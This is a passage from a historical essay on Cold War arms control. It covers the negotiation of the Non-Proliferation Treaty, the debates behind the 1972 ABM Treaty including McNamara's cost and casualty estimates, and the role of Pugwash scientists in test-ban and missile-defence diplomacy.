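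Johnson hesitated to cancel the proposed fleet formally because he did not want to offend West Germany. Cameron argues that India finally changed both governments' minds. In 1966, while China continued testing, new evidence suggested that India was moving towards a weapon, and a dispute over an unbuilt fleet began to look like a poor reason for delay. That September, the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer. The Soviets let Washington drop the plan without publicly renouncing it.

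The United States gave up fairly little with this concession, since the plan had already stalled for other reasons. But it still had to negotiate with its allies and its enemy at the same time. Selezneva calls the outcome a double compromise, because the position American diplomats brought to the Soviets was already a compromise with the Europeans. The Soviet Union had more freedom to decide for itself.

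### Drafting Articles I and II

The two governments had exchanged draft treaties in 1965. The American draft banned the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. Soviet diplomats pointed out that this would still allow a fleet under the joint control of several states. Their own draft banned any transfer to groups of states, and also denied non-nuclear states the right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Read literally, that wording might have outlawed NATO's existing arrangements. Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of the US National Security Council, thought the Soviets might drop it if the Americans gave up the multilateral force.

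The eventual agreement was close to what Keeny had suggested. On 22 September 1966 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, agreed in New York to draft the two articles together. The next day, the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes in the treaty for West Germany's benefit. The Americans felt betrayed, but three diplomats from each side spent the following week going through the text word by word. The Soviets gave up their language on participation, on training and on placing weapons in allied countries. The Americans accepted a ban on transfers to a group of states.

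They still had to find wording that both sides could defend. Gromyko wanted the text to mention military alliances, and Johnson's advisers refused because this would embarrass NATO. The negotiators eventually agreed to ban transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance without naming one.

The United States held that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, so American warheads could stay in allied countries as long as Americans kept custody of them. It gave the Soviets this interpretation in writing in April 1967. Alberque, who worked at NATO when he wrote his study, stresses that they received it without comment and never challenged it during the negotiations. Selezneva, writing for a Russian institute, reports that Moscow refused to be bound by one-sided interpretations and describes the result as an agreement to disagree. The drafting history supports Alberque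 on what the treaty allows, because Soviet negotiators had removed the words that would have banned the arrangements. But the text was vague enough that Russia could begin accusing NATO of violating it in 2014.

### What the treaty requires

In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with Article III left blank because the Western allies could not agree on inspections. They supplied it the following January. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Its main provisions place different duties on the two groups:

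| Article | States with nuclear weapons | States without them |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not transfer the weapons or control over them to anyone, or help other states to make them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons |
| III | May export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under safeguards | Must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and follow the same export rule |
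| IV | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and should help others to develop it | Keep the same right, and may expect help |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Have the same duty |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses checks called safeguards to try to make sure that nobody diverts material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce, so the agency keeps track of the material. Each non-nuclear state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites, check the operators' records against what they find, and take measurements and samples. They also leave seals and cameras, which can reveal whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the agency can't account for some of the material, its governing board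 can report the state to the UN Security Council.

Inspection works much better for sites that a government has declared than for sites it has hidden. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s even though it had signed the treaty and was under safeguards, and the agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An American report of 1946, on which the Baruch Plan drew, had already warned of this weakness. Mayhew and colleagues quote its warning that inspection alone would not be an adequate safeguard while national governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy.

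Moscow had balked at inspections for a full test ban, but it could accept this far more extensive system because the treaty sent no inspectors to the Soviet Union. The non-nuclear states had to admit inspectors, and some of America's allies disliked the idea. Several West European countries already had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and argued for months about how it would fit with the IAEA.

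Articles IV and VI were supposed to compensate the non-nuclear states, but the compensation was modest. Cameron cites the political scientist Dane Swango, who found that joining the treaty affected who received American nuclear assistance much less than people commonly assume. States could keep working with countries that had not signed, and Washington was reluctant to cut off important ones such as Brazil. Article VI requires the parties to *pursue* negotiations on disarmament but not to conclude any, and it names no weapon that anyone must give up. It did give the non-nuclear states grounds for complaint, which they can raise at the treaty's regular review conferences.

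### Collusion by the strong

Cameron thinks the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance. He quotes the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who observed in 1976 that their agreements served a shared interest in maintaining "the existing distribution of power". On this reading, the two rivals competed with each other for influence, but neither wanted third countries to change that distribution.

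The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) developed the idea into a theory in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. In their account, the superpowers had to collude because some states would go without the bomb only under pressure. But the superpowers did not have the means to coerce everyone, so most states had to comply voluntarily as part of a broader bargain. Those states were more willing to go without nuclear weapons if they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting them. Collusion also protected each superpower from the risk that the other would leave it to bear the burden of enforcement alone.

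Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and report that the data support the theory. They also conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence on superpower behaviour, since nobody can observe how many states would have built bombs without the treaty. Nine states have them today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but American security guarantees probably account for some of the difference.

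In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman overlook the wider Cold War. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' collusion to the trouble that France and China caused inside the two alliances. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the nuclear stalemate that forced the superpowers to stabilise Europe. The negotiating record supports him on Germany, which came up at nearly every meeting. He also mentions strategic parity, but the Soviet Union reached it too late to explain the compromise of 1966. Mutual vulnerability is a more plausible explanation, because Kennedy had recognised it by 1963.

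### The charge of discrimination

Many governments saw what Bull saw and resented it. Cameron reports that allies of both superpowers worried about a "condominium", with Washington and Moscow running the world together at everyone else's expense. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the treaty. France and China stayed out for decades, although it recognised their weapons. West Germany did not ratify it until 1975.

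India had the strongest complaint. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and two years later China tested a bomb. The treaty would have let China keep its arsenal while forbidding India to build one, simply because China had tested first. India also tried and failed to get an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. After signing, the superpowers kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles while asking other states to forgo nuclear weapons.

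Defenders of the treaty reply that non-nuclear states gained security, which was worth more than equality, since most would have been less safe if they and their neighbours had all built bombs. Poland, for example, gained a great deal from a treaty that kept West Germany non-nuclear. Matthew Harries, whom Cameron also cites, argues that enough governments valued this protection to accept weak promises on disarmament. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations likewise describes the system as voluntary self-restriction by countries that feel safer with it. But it adds that they feel safe largely because of American power, which suggests that the benefits depended on whom a country could rely on for protection.

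The Non-Proliferation Treaty can be unequal and still leave most of its members better off. That argument is persuasive for a country whose rivals also signed or whose ally would defend it, but weak for India. Brazil and South Africa eventually joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never officially admitted having them.

### Restraining others and restraining oneself

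The NPT suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on restraining others than on restraining themselves. It did not require either superpower to give up weapons or admit the other's inspectors, whereas the failed comprehensive test ban would have restricted both. This evidence comes from only two negotiations, and even the NPT took years, because the United States could not promise to keep nuclear weapons from its allies until it had persuaded them to accept this.

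The agreement was harder to enforce when doing so conflicted with Cold War aims. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help. In the collection of reviews, the historian Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, then the American defense secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being".

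Most of the countries the superpowers wanted to restrain depended on one of them for protection or technology, an advantage that later rivals may lack. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that nuclear weapons spread more slowly when the suppliers of nuclear technology act as a cartel, which is harder when several great powers compete. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is already eroding the cooperation that the non-proliferation system relied on.

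## Why did they agree to limit their own missile defences?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each superpower promised to leave nearly all its own people exposed to the other's missiles. American officials first suggested limits on defences in 1964. Soviet leaders found the idea perverse and took years to accept it. By the time they did, the Senate had nearly rejected the American plan for a large defence.

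### Why a defence can look threatening

A missile defence uses radars to track incoming warheads and fires interceptor missiles to try to destroy them in flight. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 500 interceptors, each of which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the first country launches everything, the interceptors stop 300 warheads and 700 get through, which is more than enough to destroy the rival.

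If the rival strikes first and destroys 800 of the warheads on the ground, only 200 remain for the reply. The rival can then fire two or three interceptors at each, and about 22 would get through. A defence that fails against a full attack can work well against a weakened one. Its owner may want it purely for protection, but the other government has to consider that it would also reduce the damage its owner would suffer in retaliation for a first strike. In a crisis, that gives the other government a reason to launch before it loses its weapons.

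In peacetime the other government can build more warheads. To get 1,000 through again it needs 1,300, because the interceptors still stop 300. The extra 300 warheads offset 500 interceptors, so the defender spends more than its rival if a warhead costs less than 1.67 times as much as an interceptor (500 divided by 300). Even if every interceptor worked, the defender would spend more if a warhead cost less than an interceptor.

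The example assumes that each interceptor targets a different warhead, that 60 per cent of interceptors succeed however heavy the attack, and that the attacker uses no decoys and wants exactly as many warheads to get through as before. If 1,000 convincing decoys flew with the 1,000 warheads, half the interceptors would be wasted on decoys and the rest would stop only 150 warheads. The price of a warhead also has to include its share of a missile, and the price of an interceptor its share of the radars. A much richer defender, though, might be willing to outspend the attacker, or think it worth paying to save some lives even if it couldn't save most.

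### McNamara's figures

In late 1966 McNamara had to make this calculation for a real system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build Nike-X, which combined new radars with two kinds of interceptor, and Congress had voted money to prepare for production. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he compared a light version, with extra protection for 25 cities, and a heavy version that did the same for 50. They would cost about $10 billion and $19 billion, and he warned that the final bill would probably be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The memorandum estimates how many million Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976:

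| American defence | Soviets strike first, no Soviet build-up | US strikes first, no Soviet build-up | Soviets strike first, after a build-up | US strikes first, after a build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | – | – |
| Light | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 |
| Heavy | 10 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

The figure of 5 million would have worried Moscow most, because an American president who expected 5 million deaths from retaliation had much less reason not to attack than one who expected 80 million. McNamara wrote that the Soviets would base their reaction on the case in which America struck first, and he called it "most unrealistic" to assume that they would do nothing. They could undo most of the light system's benefit with 200 new mobile missiles, or most of the heavy system's with 650.

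In McNamara's figures, whether building more missiles cost less than defending against them depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, they would have to spend only $1 for every $4 the United States spent on defence. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend $5 for every American $3. McNamara's case therefore relied less on relative cost than on his belief that the Soviets would spend whatever it took to keep their deterrent. His best evidence was that the United States had responded to the defence the Soviets were building around Moscow by spending heavily on ways to get through it, including a missile with three separately aimed warheads.

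### "How can one forbid defence?"

The Soviet Union shot down a ballistic missile in a test in 1961, before the United States did, and soon began building a missile defence system around Moscow, which the Americans called Galosh. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet diplomat, sums up the official view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

Some Soviet officials disagreed. In *On Libya Antimissile defense*, an excerpt from his 2007 memoirs, the diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023) recalls that his superior Kirill Novikov came to favour limits because he believed that nobody could build an effective defence of the whole country, and that trying would only provoke the other side into adding missiles. This was McNamara's argument, and since January 1964 American officials had been pressing it on the Soviet ambassador, a deputy foreign minister and scientists who attended the Pugwash conferences.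 Timerbaev kept a file of these approaches. Around the end of 1965 he took the matter to Gromyko, who sent the Politburo a proposal to study it but first struck out a three-month deadline.

Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the chief advocates of the Soviet missile defence system, then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. But in March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, to ask about an agreement that would limit both defences and offensive missiles. William Foster, the American arms control chief, was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

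Soviet officials continued to support missile defences in public and in talks with foreign leaders. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records a conversation in London in February 1967 between Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, and the British prime minister. Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But he also called defences very costly and said he understood that they stimulated the other side to build new offensive weapons. His main practical objection to limiting them was that the money saved would go into offensive weapons.

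Kosygin and President Johnson met on 23 and 25 June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson had delayed full deployment of an American missile defence system to give talks a chance, and he wanted to set a date for them. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that McNamara made his case for limiting missile defences over lunch. Kosygin answered that he would agree if the talks covered the whole arms race, including offensive weapons, and McNamara and Johnson assured him they would. Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later Johnson asked again when and where the experts could meet, and Kosygin replied that the two governments should first deal with Vietnam and the Middle East.

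Dobrynin later blamed part of the failure on the setting. In an August 1967 letter, now in the National Security Archive's collection, the American ambassador in Moscow reported Dobrynin's view that McNamara had been more convincing in private than in front of so many people. Dobrynin also said that opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute. The ambassador took him to mean the Soviet military, and gathered that the government had been debating the question at length. So by the summer of 1967 Kosygin was probably defending a position that his colleagues no longer agreed on.

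### From Glassboro to the Moscow summit

McNamara explained his reasoning to the public that September in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*. He said that a heavy American defence would lead the Soviets to increase their forces until they had cancelled it out, a process he called the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", as the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* records. He then announced that the United States would still build a thin missile defence, costing about $5 billion, against the few missiles China might have by the mid-1970s. He insisted that an agreement with Moscow remained just as urgent.

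When the NPT was signed in July 1968, the two governments promised talks on both missile defences and offensive missiles, the combination Moscow had proposed two years earlier. They were about to announce formal talks and a summit in August when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not go ahead. He left office the following January, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened under Nixon in late 1969. The invasion had delayed the talks by more than a year but had not changed either side's reasons for wanting them.

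Nixon had promised voters a missile defence, and in March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed one called Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the country. In August, as the historian John Maurer recounts in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. That autumn Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites. They had opposed strict limits on defences but now supported them, because a treaty could hold the Soviets to the same small number of sites that Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the arms control agency already wanted low limits because they thought defences were dangerous.

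In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two missile defence sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once. Settling the details took two more years, partly because the Pentagon later demanded more sites than the Soviets would have, and partly because the talks on offensive missiles were deadlocked. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

### What the treaty allowed

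Each side could build two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. The text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), contains these main limits:

- **Interceptors.** Each area could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, within a radius of 150 kilometres.
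- **Radars.** The area around the capital could have up to six small radar complexes. The missile field could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, a rule that the Soviets later broke near Krasnoyarsk.
- **New systems.** Neither side could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
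- **Monitoring.** Each side would check compliance by national technical means. Neither could interfere with the other's equipment, or deliberately hide things from it.

The treaty's rules on radars are so detailed because a government might prepare a national defence by building the radars first, since interceptors are smaller and easier to add later. In its letter sending the treaty to Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that powerful radars could provide the "base" for a national system, which Article I prohibited, even if they were built for other purposes. The treaty's monitoring clause turned an informal understanding about spy satellites into a legal duty.

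The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, as the United States did in 2002. A protocol of July 1974 cut the number of areas each side could defend from two to one. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow, and the Americans kept the site they were building at a missile field in North Dakota, so neither had to dismantle a working defence. The United States had to abandon a second site in 1972, though, which it had begun building in Montana.

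### The weapons that SALT I left free

The two leaders also signed the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons on the same day. People often call the two documents SALT I. The Interim Agreement temporarily limited the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, and the number of modern missile submarines. It did not limit warheads, so a government could replace a missile that carried one warhead with one that carried several, each aimed at a different target, and remain within the agreement.

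The United States was well ahead in these multiple-warhead missiles, but the Soviets had more missiles overall. McNamara's 1966 memorandum projected that by 1976 the United States would have about 6,900 warheads on fewer than 1,700 missiles, about four apiece, while the Soviet Union would have at most 1,600 or so. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing note known from an unofficial copy, said that the Soviets could catch up in multiple warheads, but the United States could not match their missile numbers before 1978. It added that the agreements affected no American offensive programme then under way.

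Kosygin's objection in London was thus partly right. The superpowers stopped competing in defences but went on competing in warheads, though nobody can show that money moved directly from one to the other. A main reason American engineers had developed multiple warheads was to get through Soviet defences, yet the United States kept them after the treaty limited those defences to 100 interceptors. The warheads also created a danger much like the one the treaty was meant to remove, because a side can gain by firing first if one accurate missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. The treaty kept interceptors from threatening each side's ability to retaliate, but it did not stop better missiles from doing so.

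### Did mutual vulnerability cause the treaty?

A ban on defences could make sense to both governments because each was vulnerable to the other. If neither could escape retaliation, building defences would waste money and frighten the other side into building more missiles. Novikov and McNamara, on opposite sides of the Cold War, both reasoned this way.

But mutual vulnerability can't explain why the two governments agreed when they did. Kennedy had recognised it by 1963, yet in 1967 Kosygin was still telling Johnson that defences were not the problem. Vulnerable governments may try to become less so, as both of these were doing. Before they would agree to limits, they had to be convinced that defences wouldn't work, and cost and technology help explain how that happened.

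The technical case for limiting defences was strong. McNamara said in 1967 that 400 American warheads could destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. To let fewer than 400 through, a Soviet defence would have had to stop more than 1,800. American intelligence expected the Moscow system to have between 96 and 128 launchers. Its tracking radars turned mechanically, a design the Americans had abandoned because it could follow too few targets.

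American technology was better but unproven. Only one of the first six tests of a Nike-X interceptor had fully succeeded. Nobody knew how many nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere it would take to blind the radars, or whether programmers could prepare the computers for every kind of attack. McNamara calculated that most of an earlier system, which the army had proposed in 1959, would have needed replacing almost before it was ready. These failings are part of the mutual vulnerability explanation rather than an alternative to it, because a cheap defence that worked would have ended the vulnerability.

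Parity, meaning rough equality in long-range missiles, explains the timing better. In the mid-1960s the Soviets were far behind. American intelligence expected them to have some 450 to 540 of their two newest types of intercontinental missile by mid-1968, when the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A freeze on offensive missiles then would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By 1971, according to the same estimates, the Soviets might have as many as 1,100 in all, and a freeze in 1972 preserved their lead in numbers. This supports Ferguson's claim that Moscow would not accept limits until it had caught up. But Moscow had some interest before then, since it instructed Dobrynin in March 1966 to ask about a joint limit. Parity also matters more to the Interim Agreement than to the limit on defences, where the Soviets were the ones already building a system.

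On the American side, the clearest evidence is that officials doubted Congress would pay for larger defences. In the autumn of 1969 Laird and Packard changed their estimate of what the Senate would fund, but not their view of missile defence, and they asked for more sites again as soon as senators seemed willing to protect missile fields. The 1972 briefing note also warned that the government might not get political support in a race to build defences. If the Senate had readily funded twelve sites, the Pentagon would probably have insisted on keeping them, and the Soviets would have had to decide whether to match them.

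Still, the argument about vulnerability influenced the opposition to the system. Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's former vice-president, opposed the thin defence, arguing that it would upset the nuclear balance and force another round of arms building (Minnesota Historical Society, *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System and Urges Arms Negotiations*). McNamara's reasoning thus still affected policy after he left office, because people who accepted it helped make a large defence politically difficult.

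The Soviet evidence is much weaker, consisting largely of what officials told foreigners and what a few of them remembered decades later. Timerbaev stresses that a national missile defence would have been futile and expensive, but he worked for the ministry that favoured an agreement, and the generals and designers who opposed it may have accepted it for other reasons. They had less to lose than their American counterparts, because the treaty let them keep the only system they had.

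## What did meetings between scientists contribute?

In 1964, American officials argued against missile defences to Soviet scientists as well as to diplomats. Scientists from the two countries already knew each other from Pugwash, a series of private conferences where people from both blocs had discussed nuclear dangers since 1957. Participants have since claimed some credit for the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev confirm that at least one Pugwash proposal reached both men within weeks, though it is less clear that it changed either man's mind.

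### How Pugwash began

Western scientists had almost no contact with Soviet colleagues until Stalin died in 1953. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, then began planning a conference with Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the decisive push came from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. On 9 July 1955 Russell published the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Russell wanted signatories from both left and right, but only one of the eleven, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country.

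According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, a Soviet delegation came to a preliminary meeting in London the following month, but the full conference took two years to arrange. The organisers had invited people to New Delhi for December 1956, but Russell called the meeting off after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organisers then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist, to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, came in July 1957. The organisers had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most of the agenda and decided to continue.

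Rotblat attributes this to scientific training and to the fact that about 70 per cent of those present were physicists, who knew each other's work. He ran Pugwash for years and has an obvious stake in that explanation. The rules probably helped too, because participants spoke only for themselves and the organisers kept reporters out of the smaller meetings. A scientist could therefore try out an idea that an official negotiator could not mention without seeming to offer it.

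Pugwash could not commit any government to anything, so its influence depended on what participants did when they got home. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent some of its best physicists, including Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm, and Soviet officials listened to them. The American Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference of 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

The American organisers also had to protect their reputation from their patron, Eaton, whom American newspapers called the "red capitalist". In September 1960 he told reporters that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The historian Carola Sachse finds that the angriest response came from the three Americans on Pugwash's committee, not from Washington.

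### Seismic stations without staff

By 1962 the test-ban talks were stuck on inspections, which Khrushchev regarded as a cover for spying. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London that September, scientists suggested partly replacing inspections with sealed, unstaffed seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. The stations would stand in earthquake zones, and their records would help experts tell explosions from earthquakes.

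Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev (1962) accepted the idea in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. He offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear state and more near its borders, and called this "mechanical control without men". He added that prominent American scientists had approved the suggestion, so it appeared that "the scientists are already in agreement".

In *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow transcribe Kennedy's discussion of this letter with two former ambassadors to Moscow. Llewellyn Thompson thought the stations would add some assurance, because Washington would know at once if one stopped transmitting. Charles Bohlen replied that the stations could not replace visits to suspicious sites.

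Kennedy's answer, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, followed Bohlen's argument. Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions interesting but said he read them differently. His scientists wanted far more than two or three stations, and a modest number of inspections as well. Macmillan told the House of Commons in November that a large number of instruments would need many people to service them, which could complicate matters, and that a government might tamper with the instruments. According to Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament, he also credited the proposal to three American and three Soviet scientists. Khrushchev had credited two Britons, the geophysicist Edward Bullard and William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb.

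This confusion over authorship makes it hard to say who influenced whom. If Soviet scientists helped write the proposal, Moscow may have approved it beforehand and used Pugwash to see how the West would react. If it came from Bullard and Penney, Khrushchev took up a Western idea remarkably fast.

Either way, the Soviet position moved. Khrushchev had refused all foreign monitoring on his territory since late 1961. By December 1962 he was offering three stations that international staff could visit, according to Hansard, and in January he agreed to relocate two of them to suit Kennedy. But he wanted the stations to replace most inspections, while Washington wanted them in addition to inspections. The State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, reports that a Soviet deputy foreign minister read out Khrushchev's maximum of two or three stations and two or three inspections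 by invitation. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so the stations were not needed to monitor it.

The London conference was an unlikely source for such a proposal. Dyson (1962) reported in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who attended both of that year's meetings found the small Cambridge meeting on disarmament much more useful than the large, formal one in London.

### The argument about missile defences

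At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, American participants argued that missile defences would make both countries less safe. In the best-known paper, Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann reasoned, as McNamara did later, that each side would respond to the other's defences by adding missiles. The Soviet participants were unconvinced. Nikolai Talensky, a retired Soviet general who attended Pugwash meetings, published an article that year supporting missile defences as protection against aggressors.

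The Americans continued the argument in a smaller Soviet–American study group on disarmament, which began meeting in 1964. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had been at the first Pugwash conference, led the American side, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, led the Soviet side. The group met privately, and many of the same people returned each time, so they could resume earlier arguments. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, took part several years before he negotiated the ABM Treaty. At a meeting in Moscow in December 1967, the Americans found that their Soviet colleagues had become much more receptive to limits on missile defences.

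This was only six months after Kosygin had told Johnson at Glassboro that he was shocked by McNamara's reasoning. But the Soviet foreign ministry had been considering limits since around the end of 1965, so by 1967 the scientists in Doty's group may have been following their government rather than leading it. The earlier Pugwash discussions are better evidence of influence. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had passed on some of the American approaches in Timerbaev's file, though nobody can separate the effect of their reports from that of American diplomats saying the same thing.

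### Adler and Evangelista

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, argues that contacts between experts played a large role in arms control. He describes an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Around 1960, strategists and scientists at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, including Schelling, developed the theory that nuclear rivals are safer when neither can disarm the other. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, which adopted parts of the theory as policy. They and their colleagues then shared it with Soviet experts through publications, official talks and private meetings such as Pugwash. In Adler's view, the superpowers could not have negotiated the ABM Treaty as they did without this shared theory,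 because two governments can be vulnerable to each other's attack without concluding that defending their cities is a mistake.

Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists' influence depended on how each state made decisions. Outsiders had few ways to reach Soviet leaders, but a leader with enough authority could adopt an idea quickly once he heard it. In the United States, outsiders had many routes, through Congress, government agencies and the press, but their opponents could use them too, so a good idea might go nowhere. This fits the two episodes fairly well. Khrushchev accepted the black boxes within three weeks. The argument about missile defences took years, mostly under the collective leadership that followed him, when the ministries and designers who wanted defences could hold up a decision.

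The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet participants, who could travel only with the state's permission. In 1960 the Soviet government asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow, which Rotblat considered a propaganda exercise. Aleksandr Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, formally presented the request. Rotblat got the committee to refuse, and Topchiev then privately thanked him for opposing it. The story comes from Rotblat alone, but it suggests that a delegate could carry out his instructions and still want Pugwash to remain independent. State supervision also had an advantage that critics tend to overlook, since a government that chooses and questions its delegates is likely to hear what they were told.

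Scientific training did not make people agree when they represented their governments. In the official technical talks of 1959, experts from the two countries interpreted the same seismic data along national lines, and the talks failed. The private setting of Pugwash may therefore have mattered more than the scientific method, which Rotblat emphasizes.

The leaders might also have acted in much the same way without the scientists. Khrushchev wanted a test ban that kept inspectors out, and black boxes let him look flexible without admitting many inspectors. By the late 1960s the Soviets had a costly missile defence that worked poorly, and the American Senate was turning against a large one. Adler and Evangelista can reply that a government's interests depend on what it believes, and that Soviet officials had believed defences were harmless. But most of the evidence that scientists changed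 this belief comes from the scientists themselves. For example, the Pugwash Newsletter (1964) said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal of 1962, and pointed to the close match between ideas at Pugwash and at the official talks. The ideas could equally have passed from the official talks to Pugwash. The scientists probably made agreement somewhat easier and earlier by supplying workable proposals and an argument that Soviet officials could use against the supporters of missile defence.

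### Americans near Semipalatinsk

In 1986, scientists went beyond discussion and arranged seismic monitoring of nuclear test sites, which their governments had failed to do. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had stopped nuclear testing the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the council, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev, led the project.

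American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan that July and began recording near Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. They later added two more stations in the region. They found that the hard rock there carried high-frequency waves unusually well, so instruments could detect small explosions from further away than many American officials had assumed. Soviet scientists later helped set up matching stations near the American test site in Nevada.

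The project was seriously limited as a form of verification, because when the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, they required the Americans to switch off their instruments during explosions. Gorbachev also wanted to show that a test ban could be verified before any scientist had approached him, so the case does not show that outsiders gave him the aim. Still, Soviet governments had treated foreign instruments near a test site as espionage for decades, and a private group had them running within about six weeks of signing an agreement. Evangelista's account explains this speed well, because Velikhov could go directly to Gorbachev.

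### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Scientists who share a safety technique with a rival, unlike those who share an argument, risk revealing how their own weapons work. The standard example is permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after visitors to NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying nuclear bombs with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off.

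US officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks as well. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech that officials meant the Soviets to notice. The Soviets developed comparable controls, but it is uncertain how much American hints contributed.

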